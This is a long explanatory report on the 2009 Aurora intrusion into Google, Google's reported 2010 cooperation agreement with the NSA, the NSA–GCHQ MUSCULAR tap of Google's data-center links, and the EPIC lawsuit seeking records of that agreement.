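# Google, the NSA and the tapping of its data-center links: from Operation Aurora (2010) to MUSCULAR (2013), and what AI developers can learn from it

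## What happened between Google and the NSA from 2009 to 2013?

In mid-December 2009 Google discovered that intruders operating from China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property, as it announced a month later in *A new approach to China* (2010). The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. According to press reports that neither side confirmed at the time, Google then asked the US National Security Agency (NSA) for help. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also protects the US government's own. On 30 October 2013 the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic from the private fiber-optic links between Google's data centers. The two agencies called the project MUSCULAR, and Google said it was not aware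 of it. Google's dealings with the NSA are relevant to AI developers because they now seek similar protection from their home agencies, meaning the intelligence and security agencies of the countries they are based in.

### One agency with two missions

The NSA's structure explains much of what is odd about the case. In *Presidential Transition 2009* (2008), a briefing book for the incoming Obama administration, the agency described its "two inextricably connected missions". One is signals intelligence, which involves intercepting foreign communications and breaking codes when necessary, and the other is information assurance, which involves keeping outsiders out of classified and national-security systems. A single director ran both and also commanded the military's network-warfare component.

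The NSA's mission to protect government systems can involve it with companies like Google because the government depends largely on commercial technology. An NSA official, Diane Janosek, explained this in a court declaration after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued for records of the agency's dealings with Google. According to FindLaw's text of *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, the NSA looks for vulnerabilities in the products the government buys and may act on the ones that endanger government systems.

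The NSA's missions of defending networks and collecting intelligence support each other. In its briefing book, the NSA attributed its strength in network defense partly to what it learned from signals intelligence, so a company that asks the agency about a Chinese hacking group is asking, in large part, for information obtained by spying. But the missions also conflict. Lyngaas (2016), in the trade magazine FCW, described a defensive directorate whose work included discovering software flaws and a collecting directorate whose work included exploiting them. Once the defensive directorate gets a flaw repaired, the collecting directorate can no longer exploit it.

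The NSA seems at times to have used the same system, called Turmoil, for both network defense and collection. *Google's secret NSA alliance* (Harris, 2014), an excerpt from Harris's book on the NSA and industry, describes Turmoil as picking out threatening traffic as part of the NSA's network defense. The same name appears on an NSA slide for the equipment that took in traffic at the MUSCULAR site. The shared name doesn't show that anything Google handed over for its own defense was used in the tap, and Harris offers no evidence that it was.

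In 2016 the NSA set out to merge the two directorates, against the advice of a presidential review group, as emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016) pointed out. The agency now calls information assurance "cybersecurity."

GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, is the British signals intelligence agency and one of the NSA's closest partners. Like the NSA, it handles both signals intelligence and information assurance. In a leaked policy page, GCHQ noted that it obtains data for these two functions under different legal regimes, with different rules on examining the data of people in Britain. Its staff had also reviewed how GovCertUK, which helps organizations that believe they are under electronic attack, handles the data those organizations hand over. A company in Google's position would want to know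 which set of rules applies to its data once an agency has it.

### Why the data moved, and why it moved unencrypted

In a post of 4 March 2010, Google (2010) promoted replication as a feature of its office software. It explained that it copied every action a user took in Gmail to two data centers at once, so that if one failed, the other could take over almost immediately. Google aimed to lose no data, while by its account a large firm running its own mail system might accept losing up to an hour of mail. Having several live copies also let Google shift load between sites instead of keeping a spare site idle. All of this required very fast connections between the data centers.

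As a side effect, a user's mail travels even when the user does nothing with it. Barton Gellman, who broke the MUSCULAR story for the Post, told PBS NewsHour that somebody in Boise might log on and reach a server in Finland, which would fetch the account's data from South America, and that five years of e-mail might cross the wire in one package. Something similar happened at Yahoo, whose links the agencies also tapped. The NSA (2013) noted in an internal weekly report that Yahoo had been moving entire mail accounts between sites since July 2012, for reasons the agency could not work out. Analysts complained about the volume of data.

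Before January 2010, Gmail encrypted traffic between Google and its users only if they chose that option. Right after the intrusion, Google turned encryption on for everyone. This traffic crosses networks that neither the user nor Google controls, such as the wireless network in a café, where many people could listen in. Traffic between data centers ran over lines that Google owned or leased, as Gellman, Lindeman and Soltani (2013) explained in *How the NSA Is Infiltrating Private Networks*. Insiders told the Post that they had had reason to think such private networks were safe from prying eyes. Link encryption would have scrambled the traffic between data centers so that a tap yielded only ciphertext. But it would have required extra equipment and processing on very busy lines to stop an attacker who could physically reach the cable, so a sensible engineer in 2010 could have considered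 it a fairly low priority.

This reasoning is weak because a company could have private use of the fiber without being the only one with physical access to it. People familiar with the two companies' infrastructure thought the cables probably belonged to carriers such as Level 3, Verizon, BT and Vodafone, according to *What are SIGADs starting with DS for?* (2013), an Electrospaces blog post analyzing the leaked slides. Intelligence agencies, unlike other attackers, routinely gain access to carriers' cables.

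### What Google and the government could offer each other

Threat intelligence is information about who attackers are, which tools and addresses they use, and what they are after. A simple example is an attack signature, a recognizable trace of a known intrusion that a defender can use to block the next attempt. Nakashima (2010), in *Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks*, reported that the NSA's expertise came partly from analyzing such signatures from earlier attacks.

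Counterintelligence is a government's work against foreign spies, which begins with finding out who is spying and on whom. For example, according to Harris, government analysts concluded that a unit of China's People's Liberation Army had directed the Aurora intrusion.

The same evidence can serve both purposes. Knowing which unit was responsible could help Google decide which addresses to block and whether to stay in China. Harris wrote that Google had shown it knew a lot about Chinese spies, and that the NSA wanted to find out how much. Google therefore had something to offer the NSA when it asked for help.

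### The order of events, and the order in which Google learned of them

| Date | Event | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | The MUSCULAR site in Britain starts operating | 4 November 2013 |
| 24 November 2009 | A GCHQ developer lists "google" among the account types that MUSCULAR's targeting software supports | 26 November 2013 |
| Mid-December 2009 | Google detects the intrusion | 12 January 2010 |
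| 12 January 2010 | Google announces the intrusion and says it is working with "the relevant U.S. authorities" | Same day |
| 4 February 2010 | The Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal report that Google has gone to the NSA; EPIC requests the records | Same day |
| May 2010 | New equipment doubles the intake at the MUSCULAR site | 4 November 2013 |
| 11 May 2012 | A federal appeals court rules that the NSA may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds such records (a Glomar response) | Same day |
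| June 2013 | The press discloses PRISM, under which the NSA obtains users' data from US internet companies by legal compulsion | Same day |
| 30 October 2013 | The Washington Post discloses MUSCULAR | Same day |

MUSCULAR was already running when Google and the NSA were working out their agreement in early 2010, but Google did not learn of it until 2013. The July 2009 date comes from an NSA slide deck, *The Cryptologic Provider of Intelligence from Global High-Capacity Telecommunications Systems* (2013), where the entry for MUSCULAR reads "Operational July 2009" and places the site in the United Kingdom. This was five months before Google noticed the Chinese intruders. The November date comes from a leaked GCHQ e-mail, *MUSCULAR and realms* (2009). A "realm" is a type of account identifier, and the developer wrote that the software would activate search terms for only four of them: general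 e-mail addresses, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Passport. The upgrade from 10 to 20 gigabits came in May 2010, about three months after Nakashima reported that Google and the NSA were finalizing their agreement.

The published record does not show when the agencies first copied traffic from Google's data-center links. The British site was a large international access point, and the agencies could have used it to collect ordinary messages to and from Google users well before anyone there learned to unpack Google's internal formats. The 2009 e-mail does not mention data centers. The earliest date that the Post attached to records from Google's internal network is 9 January 2013, in a top-secret accounting of the previous 30 days, and the operation was clearly mature by then. So the site was running before Google asked for help, and the copying of Google's internal traffic began between July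 2009 and the end of 2012. The copying probably overlapped with the cooperation, though no document published so far proves it.

### How good the evidence is

Evidence of the tapping comes from the agencies' own documents, while evidence of the cooperation between Google and the NSA comes mostly from unnamed sources, even though neither party was nearly as anxious to hide the cooperation.

Court records and documents released by the government, including e-mails, are the firmest evidence because nobody disputes that they are genuine, but they settle only narrow questions. The appeals court in the EPIC case held that the NSA did not have to say whether it had worked with Google, and noted in a footnote that the agency had never officially acknowledged a collaborative relationship with the company. The court did not decide whether the two had worked together, so the ruling is not proof of a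 secret partnership.

Leaked documents are by far the best evidence for MUSCULAR. Insiders wrote them for other insiders, at the time, with no public audience to impress. The White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to confirm or deny the Post's account. But the documents are fragments, full of blacked-out passages and jargon, and competent people have misread them. The Post at first took the letters in MUSCULAR's designator, DS-200B, to refer to an Australian agency and later corrected this to GCHQ. The Register's *Microsoft, HURTING after NSA backdooring, vows to now harden its pipe* (2013) quoted the GCHQ developer as saying that the NSA could send over whatever realms it liked, but left out the rest of his sentence, which said that the targeting would go nowhere outside the four supported types. Dates also need checking. *Special Source Operations*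 (2013), the Snowden Archive's catalogue entry for the slide deck, gives the deck's creation date as January 2010, which cannot be right because the slides mention equipment installed that May. Leaked documents are therefore strong evidence that a program existed and roughly when, but weaker evidence of its scale or of what an unexplained term means.

People quoted by name can be held to what they say, so their statements tend to be true and carefully limited. On the day of the MUSCULAR story, a reporter asked the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, whether the agency had broken into Google's and Yahoo's databases. He replied that it had no access to the companies' servers. As Reason noted, the Post had written about the circuits between data centers, not about servers, and neither Alexander nor the reporter had yet read the story. His answer could be accurate without contradicting the report.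 Similarly, when an NSA spokeswoman said in February 2010 that the agency worked with "a broad range of commercial partners", she neither confirmed nor denied anything about Google.

Almost everything known about the terms of the cooperation comes from anonymous officials and other unnamed sources, the weakest kind. Nakashima and Harris, writing four years apart, were both told that the arrangement did not let the NSA read users' e-mail. The matching reports are some evidence that this is true, but people close to the deal had every reason to say so, and the two reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. Their accounts differ on what Google gave in return. Nakashima's sources said Google might share the types of malicious code it had seen. Harris's officials said the company agreed to provide information about traffic on its networks, which could cover much more.

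## What did the Aurora intruders take from Google?

In January 2010, Google confirmed that the intruders had stolen unspecified intellectual property and gained limited access to two Gmail accounts. Later press reports, both based on unnamed sources, described two more serious losses: the source code of the system that checks users' passwords, and a database of Gmail accounts under court-ordered US surveillance.

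### From a chat message to the source code

The intruders got in through a chat message. A Google employee in China received an instant message, clicked on a link in it and landed on a malicious website, according to an April 2010 New York Times report summarized in IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System*. In a 2021 book excerpted by Literary Hub, Nicole Perlroth, a reporter who had interviewed Google's security staff, wrote that several employees in the Beijing office clicked on the link. She wrote that it came with the words "Go Kill Yourself" and that the website was on a server in Taiwan.

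The website exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. A browser stores each element of a web page in memory and keeps a pointer to it, which records its location. Internet Explorer could delete an element and then keep using its pointer, according to CIRCL's vulnerability record *fkie_cve-2010-0249* (2010). An attacker who had since put his own data in that location could get the browser to run his code.

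Google could not have patched the flaw in December because it was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker had not yet issued a fix. Microsoft (2010) published a security advisory on 14 January, two days after Google's announcement, and released a fix a week later. A newer browser might have helped. McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"* noted that a memory protection could defeat the only known version of the exploit, and Internet Explorer 8 turned this protection on by default.

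The exploit downloaded a program that installed a Trojan, later named Hydraq. The Trojan ran whenever the computer started and contacted a remote server, through which the intruders could view, create and change files. The campaign got its name from file paths that the programmers had left in the malware.

The best technical description of what came next is Stamos's *"Aurora" Response Recommendations* (2010), which covers the campaign as a whole, not Google in particular. It draws on investigations that his security firm, iSEC Partners, carried out with several victims. The intruders typically used administrator credentials stored on the first computer to gain more control over the company's Windows network. They then copied the password database from the server that held the network's accounts, and could crack the passwords in their own time. With working passwords they could log in through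 the company's remote-access service and no longer depended on their malware. Stamos thought that none of the techniques was particularly new, but that few companies could cope with attackers this patient. Every victim his firm worked with had antivirus software, and it stopped none of the intrusions.

According to the Times' source, the intruders moved from the employee's computer to those of an important group of developers at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They eventually gained control of the developers' code repository. Google noticed because it had just installed new tripwires on its network. According to Perlroth, an intern saw the alarm and at first assumed another intern had set it off. The activity died down the next afternoon, California time, and resumed that evening, which suggested that the intruders were working in a different time zone.

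Code repositories were an easy target at the time. In CRN's *RSA: Aurora Hackers Targeted Google Source Code*, George Kurtz of McAfee said that many companies guarded their financial systems closely but left their code open to almost anyone inside the network. An intruder could alter the code as well as copy it, which is arguably worse, but Google reported only theft. McAfee also found security holes in Perforce, the repository software that Google used, but these probably don't explain the theft. The trade magazine CIO noted that they had little to do with the attacks.

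### The password system and the Gmail accounts

The password system, called Gaia, let people sign in once and then use Gmail and most of Google's other services. CBS News' *Cyberattack Targeted Google Password System*, also following the Times, reported that the raid on Gaia lasted less than two days and that the intruders did not appear to have taken Gmail users' passwords. They reportedly took Gaia's code, which they could search for weaknesses that Google didn't know about. Independent experts considered this a faint possibility, but Google couldn't rule it out without rewriting the whole system.

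The claim about Gaia comes from one person with direct knowledge of the investigation. Harris gave a similar account four years later. Google's announcement did not name any product, so Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* seems mistaken in reporting that Google said the hackers stole its search engine's source code.

Google said more about Gmail. It had evidence that a primary goal of the attackers was to access the accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and it believed they had failed. The attackers had apparently reached two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the account's creation date, but not the text of any message.

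Google also found that outsiders had been routinely getting into the accounts of dozens of people in the US, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. Google said this was separate from the attack on its network. The outsiders had most likely tricked these users into revealing their passwords or put malware on their computers. Even a perfectly secure Google network would not have protected these users, a difference that some later press accounts blur by treating the account break-ins as a second branch of Aurora.

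### The list of surveillance orders

In May 2013, former US officials told the Washington Post that the intruders had also got into a database Google had never mentioned, which flagged Gmail accounts subject to court-ordered wiretaps (Schwartz 2013, *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation*).

A spy service could use this information to learn which of its agents are under suspicion. If the FBI suspects somebody of spying for China and gets a court order to monitor his Gmail account, it has to serve the order on Google, which then has a record that the account is under surveillance. If Chinese intelligence gets hold of that record, it can call the agent home, tell him to destroy evidence, or leave him in place and use the account to feed the FBI false information. If an agent's account isn't on the list, his handlers have some reason to think that nobody has noticed him.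 David Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, said in April 2013 that a spy service could look for this information at the FBI, which was presumably difficult, or at the companies that had received the orders.

The Post's report is plausible, and several former officials stood behind it, but nobody has confirmed it on the record. Google declined to comment, and the Post could not say how much the intruders had learned. One former official cautioned that the whole operation might have been an attempt to mislead US intelligence. Aucsmith said that the same attackers had looked for accounts under wiretap orders at Microsoft. That would independently support the report, but Microsoft then stated that the Aurora attacks had not breached its network. Both statements can be true if the attackers tried and failed, although it's then less clear how Microsoft could tell what they were looking for.

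The Post also reported that Google told the FBI about the database soon after discovering the breach. But the company refused access to an FBI supervisor who handled Chinese espionage cases and wanted to run a national security investigation at its headquarters.

Chinese hackers seem to have gone after such records again. US officials blame a group called Salt Typhoon for breaking into telecommunications companies including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. In 2024 the group also reached systems used for court-authorized wiretap requests, according to TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised*. Livemint's *China-linked hackers breached email systems used by US congressional staff, report says* cites a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the matter said China's Ministry of State Security ran the operation. The Chinese embassy denied it.

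The Salt Typhoon hackers took more than a list of names; they also recorded phone calls of "very senior" American political figures, according to a White House official. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* reports that a September 2025 FBI advisory called the campaign "indiscriminate" and counted victims in more than 80 countries. By that description, the wiretap systems were one of many targets, whereas the former officials described the Google database as something the Aurora intruders had specifically sought.

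Official findings from 2026 mostly concern how exposed the networks were. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered a House investigation into three Chinese state-owned firms that still had equipment and data-center space in the US. One network with ties to these firms appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the government had received a warning about "perilous" weaknesses in the national networks four years earlier.

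The FBI may no longer be the harder target Aucsmith took it for. In March 2026 it confirmed suspicious activity on its networks. A source told Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (*FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, 2026) that the incident involved the system the bureau uses to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants. It was not clear whether Salt Typhoon was involved.

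### Google's own investigation

Google did most of the investigating itself. By Perlroth's account, the effort grew from one conference room to a previously empty building with some 250 employees. Google first called Mandiant, a private firm that specializes in responding to breaches, for outside help. It questioned employees whose computers had opened unusual files and soon ruled out an insider. It also hired security specialists on the spot, some from the NSA, with signing bonuses of $100,000.

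Google's most aggressive step was to go after the attackers' own equipment. It traced the stolen data to a server in Taiwan, and a former senior intelligence official told Harris that the company then "broke in to the server". Harris compares this to a homeowner following a robber home, which no law forbids. The comparison doesn't cover entering the robber's house, though, and Harris concedes that nobody has explained how Google got in. He adds that removing or deleting data would have been illegal, and that Google destroyed nothing. All of this depends on one unnamed official, and Google's announcement does not mention a server in Taiwan.

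Harris writes that the investigation uncovered evidence of break-ins at nearly three dozen other companies. Google shared its findings with those companies, law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Corporate executives had been quietly urging officials for years to accuse China in public. But government analysts weren't sure that Google's evidence proved where the attacks came from, and officials thought relations with China were too fragile to risk a public accusation.

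Google went ahead anyway. James Steinberg, then deputy secretary of state, learned of the plan at a cocktail party the evening before the announcement. On 12 January Google published its account and said it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine, even if that meant leaving the country. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton asked China for an explanation the same night. Steinberg told Harris the announcement was useful because officials could now discuss Chinese spying without relying on classified sources.

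### Why the number of victims varies

Google announced that at least twenty other large companies had also been targeted. A month later, Stamos wrote that Google had notified more than 30 companies and that the attackers might have targeted over a hundred. Schwartz gives a figure of at least 34 companies, including Adobe, Juniper, Morgan Stanley and Northrop Grumman.

The difference arises partly because investigators kept finding more victims, and partly because "targeted" can mean that a company's staff received a malicious link, that the malware ran there, or that the company lost data. Microsoft was targeted in the first sense but, if its denial is right, not in the other two.

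The hardest problem is deciding which intrusions belong to the same campaign. Stamos warned that it was hard to tell how closely the attackers in the larger count were related to those who broke into Google. In 2012, the security company Symantec attributed three years of attacks to a single group, partly because the attackers reused components. By 2014, Symantec thought several groups might be sharing the same tools. If so, finding Aurora's tools on a company's computers does not show that the group that broke into Google put them there.

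### What Google could not find out alone

In its announcement, Google said the attack originated in China but did not directly accuse the Chinese government of carrying it out. The next day, Villeneuve (2010) noted in *Google's New Approach* that the government's role was unclear.

Outside analysts studied the malware, but it didn't settle who the intruders worked for or what they wanted. Sophos' *Operation Aurora* describes an unusual error-checking routine in Hydraq, which used a table of 16 constants where most programs use 256. The only matching source code the analyst could find came from a Chinese-language paper. This is decent evidence that the programmer read Chinese, but it reveals little about who employed him, and the analyst saw no "hard evidence" of state involvement. According to another malware report, summarized in Help Net Security's *Operation Aurora malware investigated*,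 the ultimate goal was probably money, and the break-ins to dissidents' accounts might have been a distraction.

To learn more, an investigator had to recognize the attackers from their other operations. Mandiant had encountered the group before, and the NSA was tracking it under the classified name Legion Yankee, as one of more than two dozen Chinese hacking groups. Published accounts disagree about who it was. The officials Harris cites named a unit of the People's Liberation Army. Perlroth calls the group a government contractor, and she distinguishes the army's own hackers from the freelancers whom the Ministry of State Security hired partly so that Beijing could deny responsibility.

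Symantec published its account of the group's other operations almost three years after the intrusion. Google needed that information sooner because it had said it would settle the future of its Chinese business with Beijing within weeks. Its co-founder Sergey Brin learned some of it in a classified government briefing.

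## What did Google and the NSA agree to in 2010?

Neither Google nor the NSA has published the text of an agreement. The terms are known only from two newspaper reports of 4 February 2010 and Harris's 2014 book, all based largely on unnamed sources. By these accounts, the NSA would study the intrusion and look for flaws in Google's products, and Google would supply data and receive intelligence about foreign hackers. Released e-mails show that Google also took part in a separate program of classified meetings. EPIC sued to obtain the agreement but lost, because the courts let the NSA refuse to say whether one existed.

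### The reports of February 2010

The Washington Post reported that Google had approached the NSA shortly after the attacks and that the two were still working out an agreement. According to AFP's *Google, US intel to team up to fight cyberattacks* (2010), which summarized the Post's story, the NSA would assess weaknesses in Google's hardware and software and judge how sophisticated the intruders were, so that Google could tell whether it had the right defenses. Google would share the types of malicious code it had found but no proprietary data. A senior defense official told the Post that he would ask any company that came to him for help what it knew about the events in its system and which deficiencies it thought the attackers had used.

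According to a Wall Street Journal article cited in EPIC's lawsuit complaint, the NSA's general counsel drafted a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) within 24 hours of Google's announcement on 12 January. The complaint appears in EPIC's *Joint Appendix*, the file of court papers for the later appeal. A CRADA is a contract under which a US agency and a company do joint technical work without the agency paying the company. The draft authorized the NSA to "examine some of the data related to the intrusion into Google's systems". This permission is fairly narrow because it covers evidence of a break-in, not Google's systems in general. The evidence could still include personal data if, for example, the intruders had opened users' records.

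Accounts differ somewhat on when Google went to the NSA. A person familiar with the investigation said that NSA officials had heard only rumors of the attack until Google announced it, according to a short version of the Journal's story carried by Fox News. If so, Google didn't tell the NSA for about a month after noticing the intruders. The Post's account suggests an earlier approach. Harris writes that Google alerted both the NSA and the FBI, but he doesn't give a date. He explains that the FBI could investigate the break-in as a crime, but the NSA needed an agreement because it couldn't come in and help assess the break-in without Google's permission.

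It's also unclear when the draft became a contract. The Post described the deal as unfinished three weeks after the NSA's lawyer had supposedly drafted it. eWeek later wrote that, according to the Journal, the two sides had finalized the agreement within 24 hours. EPIC wrote in a heading of its complaint that the NSA and Google "Entered Into" a CRADA, although the paragraphs under it mention only a draft. In its formal answer, the NSA neither admitted nor denied this and referred the court to the newspaper articles. Harris wrote in 2014 that Google had signed about a year after joining PRISM, which would put the signing in early 2010.

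The Post's sources also said the NSA would not read users' e-mail or searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Post reports on partnership between Google and the NSA to prevent cyberattacks*. *Google to Partner with NSA for Cyber-Security* (Prince, 2010) summarized the story as saying the deal would let the two sides share information without breaking the law or Google's privacy policies. But Harris points out that Google's terms of service already allowed it to share users' personal information with outside organizations, including government agencies, to deal with security problems. Google could therefore have given the NSA a good deal of personal information without violating its own terms.

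### How a CRADA works

A CRADA is an odd contract to use after a break-in, because Congress designed it to bring technology to market. ABA Journal's *Google Seeks Help from Spy Agency on Hack Attacks, Raising Privacy Concerns*, citing the New York Times, traces the CRADA to the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986. Under that act, an agency can agree in writing to work with a company on a specific project that promotes the commercial use of government technology. Harris traces it to a 1980 law, which the 1986 act amended, so both are right in a sense.

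As Harris describes the usual arrangement, the agency and the company work together to develop something, such as a device or a technique. The government doesn't pay the company, but it can cover the research costs and lend its staff and facilities. Each side may keep the results private until it chooses to disclose them. The company ends up with the exclusive patent rights to build whatever they designed, and the government may use any information the work generates.

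Some of these terms would suit a company whose source code had just been stolen. NSA analysts could work on Google's evidence without Google hiring them, and both sides could keep their findings private. But Google probably didn't need a CRADA just to hand over evidence. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the Post that companies already had statutory authority to share information with the government to protect their property rights. The CRADA's main value to Google was presumably what the NSA provided in return.

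The main concern for a company in this position is the government's right to use information from the joint work. If the usual rule applied, the NSA could have used what it learned about Google's network for purposes other than defending Google. Google and the NSA may have agreed on a stricter rule, but no such rule appears in the published accounts.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the arrangement fairly ordinary. According to a summary by IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals, he told the Times that companies often ask the NSA to look at their code. He called this "the other side of the NSA". In *Cybersecurity is Not Your Gig, NSA!*, German (2010) objected on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union that the NSA was mainly a spy agency.

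### Harris's fuller account

Officials who knew the details told Harris that Google agreed to provide information about traffic on its networks in exchange for what the NSA knew about foreign hackers. Like the Post, he reports that the NSA could evaluate Google's hardware and software for vulnerabilities. He adds that the agency could analyze past intrusions to help trace them to their source.

"Information about traffic" could mean a short list of the servers that the intruders' malware contacted, or records of who connected to Google, when and from where, for millions of people. Even those records would be consistent with the assurance that the NSA couldn't read users' mail, because they contain no messages. Harris seems to lean toward the broader reading, since he calls Google "effectively a directory of people using the Internet" and notes that it knows their e-mail addresses, what they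 search for and where they are when they log in. But he is describing what Google held and why the NSA might have wanted it, and he doesn't report that Google handed any of it over under the agreement.

The review of Google's products would have appealed to Google because, according to Harris, the NSA collects more zero-day vulnerabilities than anyone else, so it could recognize weaknesses that Google's engineers had missed. But the NSA could also keep a newly found flaw for its own use. Harris writes that the agency pays some companies to leave flaws unrepaired so that it can spy on foreign governments that use their products, though he doesn't report such an arrangement with Google. He also doesn't say whether the NSA had to tell Google about every flaw it found, which would have determined how much the review was worth.

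Shortly after the announcement, the government gave Sergey Brin a temporary security clearance so he could attend the classified briefing on the intrusion. In Harris's view, the analysts' finding about who had directed the intrusion was the most specific information Google could get about where it came from.

Since 2008, the NSA had been offering chief executives temporary clearances like Brin's, some valid for only a day. Harris puts the number of recipients in the hundreds. A telecommunications executive who had attended several of the classified briefings told Harris they took place about three times a year. Executives had to sign an agreement not to disclose anything they learned, and officials warned them that violating it meant prison. Some left frightened enough to hire a private security firm such as Mandiant.

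This secrecy limits how much a briefing can help a company defend itself. An executive bound by such an agreement couldn't tell the company's engineers which hostile addresses to block unless the engineers also had clearances or the government released the details separately. A briefing is more useful for decisions that executives make themselves, such as whether to stay in China.

### Did Google and the NSA build a monitoring system?

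Harris also suggests that Google and the NSA built a device or technique for monitoring intrusions into Google's network. Unlike the exchange of information, this is his own inference. He bases it partly on the type of contract, since a CRADA is supposed to produce something. He also relies on an NSA spokeswoman's reference to "tailored solutions", which he took to mean that the NSA had got its own tool for collecting intelligence.

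The full statement, which Infosecurity Magazine printed, doesn't support this reading. The spokesperson first declined to comment on relationships that the NSA "may or may not have" with US companies, then said that, as "a general matter", the agency works with commercial partners under its information assurance mission to provide "secure tailored solutions for DoD and national security systems customers". The customers are the people who run Department of Defense (DoD) and other national security systems, and the solutions are products that keep those systems secure, such as an encrypted phone for officials. This has nothing to do with intelligence gathering, and Harris himself quotes the part about information assurance and Defense Department customers.

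The government's brief in EPIC's court file shows that the NSA also used almost the same words in its letter of 10 March 2010 rejecting EPIC's request for records. The NSA wrote that letter to avoid saying whether it had a relationship with Google, so it is unlikely to have hinted there at a secret joint project. The phrase looks like stock language that the press office and the records office both used.

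The argument from the type of contract is better, because a CRADA normally aims at a product. If Google supplied traffic information continuously, somebody must have set up a way to collect and send it. But the Journal described this draft as permission to examine data, and Harris concedes that it isn't clear what the two sides built. His explanation of how a monitoring tool could have supplied Turmoil and a companion system, Turbine, which determines whether to block suspicious traffic and can help attack its source, is a guess based on the earlier guess. The claim that Google agreed to share traffic information doesn't depend on either guess, since officials told Harris that directly.

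### The Enduring Security Framework

The best evidence of cooperation is a handful of e-mails from 2011 and 2012 between Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, and two of Google's leaders, Brin and Eric Schmidt. They became widely known in May 2014 through an Al Jazeera story. Schneier (2014), in *Correspondence Between the NSA and Google Leaked*, first described them as a leak, then added a correction saying that somebody had obtained them through a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal agencies' records. Their authenticity is therefore not in doubt.

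The e-mails concern a program called the Enduring Security Framework. In June 2012, Schmidt and Alexander (2012) exchanged messages about an upcoming meeting, and Alexander explained the program's purpose. The deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security and 18 American chief executives had started it about three years earlier to work on important, generally classified security problems that no single company or agency could solve alone.

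According to Alexander's message, a project began with a few companies and the government agreeing on how to deal with a threat. The NSA then invited the chief executives of the key companies to a classified briefing on the threat and asked them to commit their companies to the solution. One completed project had taken 18 months and secured the BIOS, the built-in software that starts up a computer. Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft were the main companies involved.

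This fits Harris's account of an executive briefing in 2010, where NSA officials told computer manufacturers about a firmware flaw that could let a hacker turn a machine "into a brick", and the chief executives ordered it fixed. They already knew about the flaw, so the briefing seems to have added urgency more than information. The e-mail makes his description of the briefings more credible, though it doesn't prove every detail.

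Google's part concerned mobile devices. By June 2012 a group made up mainly of Google, Apple and Microsoft had agreed on core security principles for them. Alexander invited Schmidt to a four-hour meeting on 8 August at a secure facility near San Jose's airport, which would include a classified briefing on mobile threats. He wrote that Google's help in refining, engineering and deploying the solutions would be essential. Schmidt sent a friendly reply within hours but declined because he was unlikely to be in California that week.

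Brin was more involved. In December 2011 Alexander thanked him for the contributions that three Google employees had made to the program that year: Vint Cerf, one of the founders of the internet, and the security engineers Eric Grosse and Adrian Ludwig. Alexander hoped to see Brin at a meeting of the program's executive steering group on 19 January 2012, and Brin replied that he was looking forward to it. In his later message to Schmidt, Alexander mentioned that Brin had attended previous sessions. He also called Brin a "key member of the Defense Industrial Base", a term for the companies that supply the military. This may have been flattery, but it suggests that Alexander saw Google as a supplier to the government as well as a company that had once asked for help.

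The e-mails contain no mention of the Chinese intrusion, a CRADA or data from Google's network. The program also started in about 2009, so it can't simply be the 2010 agreement under another name. Schneier found no smoking gun in the e-mails and thought Al Jazeera had made too much of them, though he noted that they showed a closer relationship than either side had previously admitted. That seems right. They show that Google engineers worked with the NSA on at least one security program in 2011, and that Google's leaders were on first-name terms with the agency's director. According to Silicon UK, Google responded that it always talked to experts, including the US government, about threats so that its users would be better protected.

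EPIC's *New Documents Reveal Close Ties Between NSA and Tech Companies* (2014) linked the e-mails to EPIC's earlier, much less successful attempt to find out about the 2010 agreement.

### EPIC v. NSA

On 4 February 2010, the day of the newspaper reports, EPIC filed a FOIA request with the NSA for three categories of records:

1. Any agreement between the NSA and Google on cybersecurity, whether final or in draft.
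2. Communications between the two about Gmail, including Google's decision not to encrypt it routinely before 13 January 2010.
3. Communications about the NSA's role in Google's decision not to encrypt services such as Google Docs routinely.

The questions about encryption came from an older dispute. In March 2009, EPIC had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the security of Google's online services, according to its case page. Security researchers wrote to Schmidt in June with similar concerns. EPIC wanted to know whether the NSA had a role in Google's delay in encrypting Gmail by default. EPIC (2011) later wrote that an agreement could reveal that the NSA was developing technical standards that would make surveillance easier. The third category was worded as if the NSA had a role in Google's decisions, but this was a suspicion, and EPIC's complaint offered no evidence for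 it.

The NSA answered on 10 March with a Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny that requested records exist. The name comes from the Glomar Explorer, a ship about which the CIA refused to say whether it had records of its contacts with the press. EPIC appealed within the NSA, got no answer, and sued in September 2010. Judge Richard Leon ruled for the NSA in July 2011, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld his decision on 11 May 2012.

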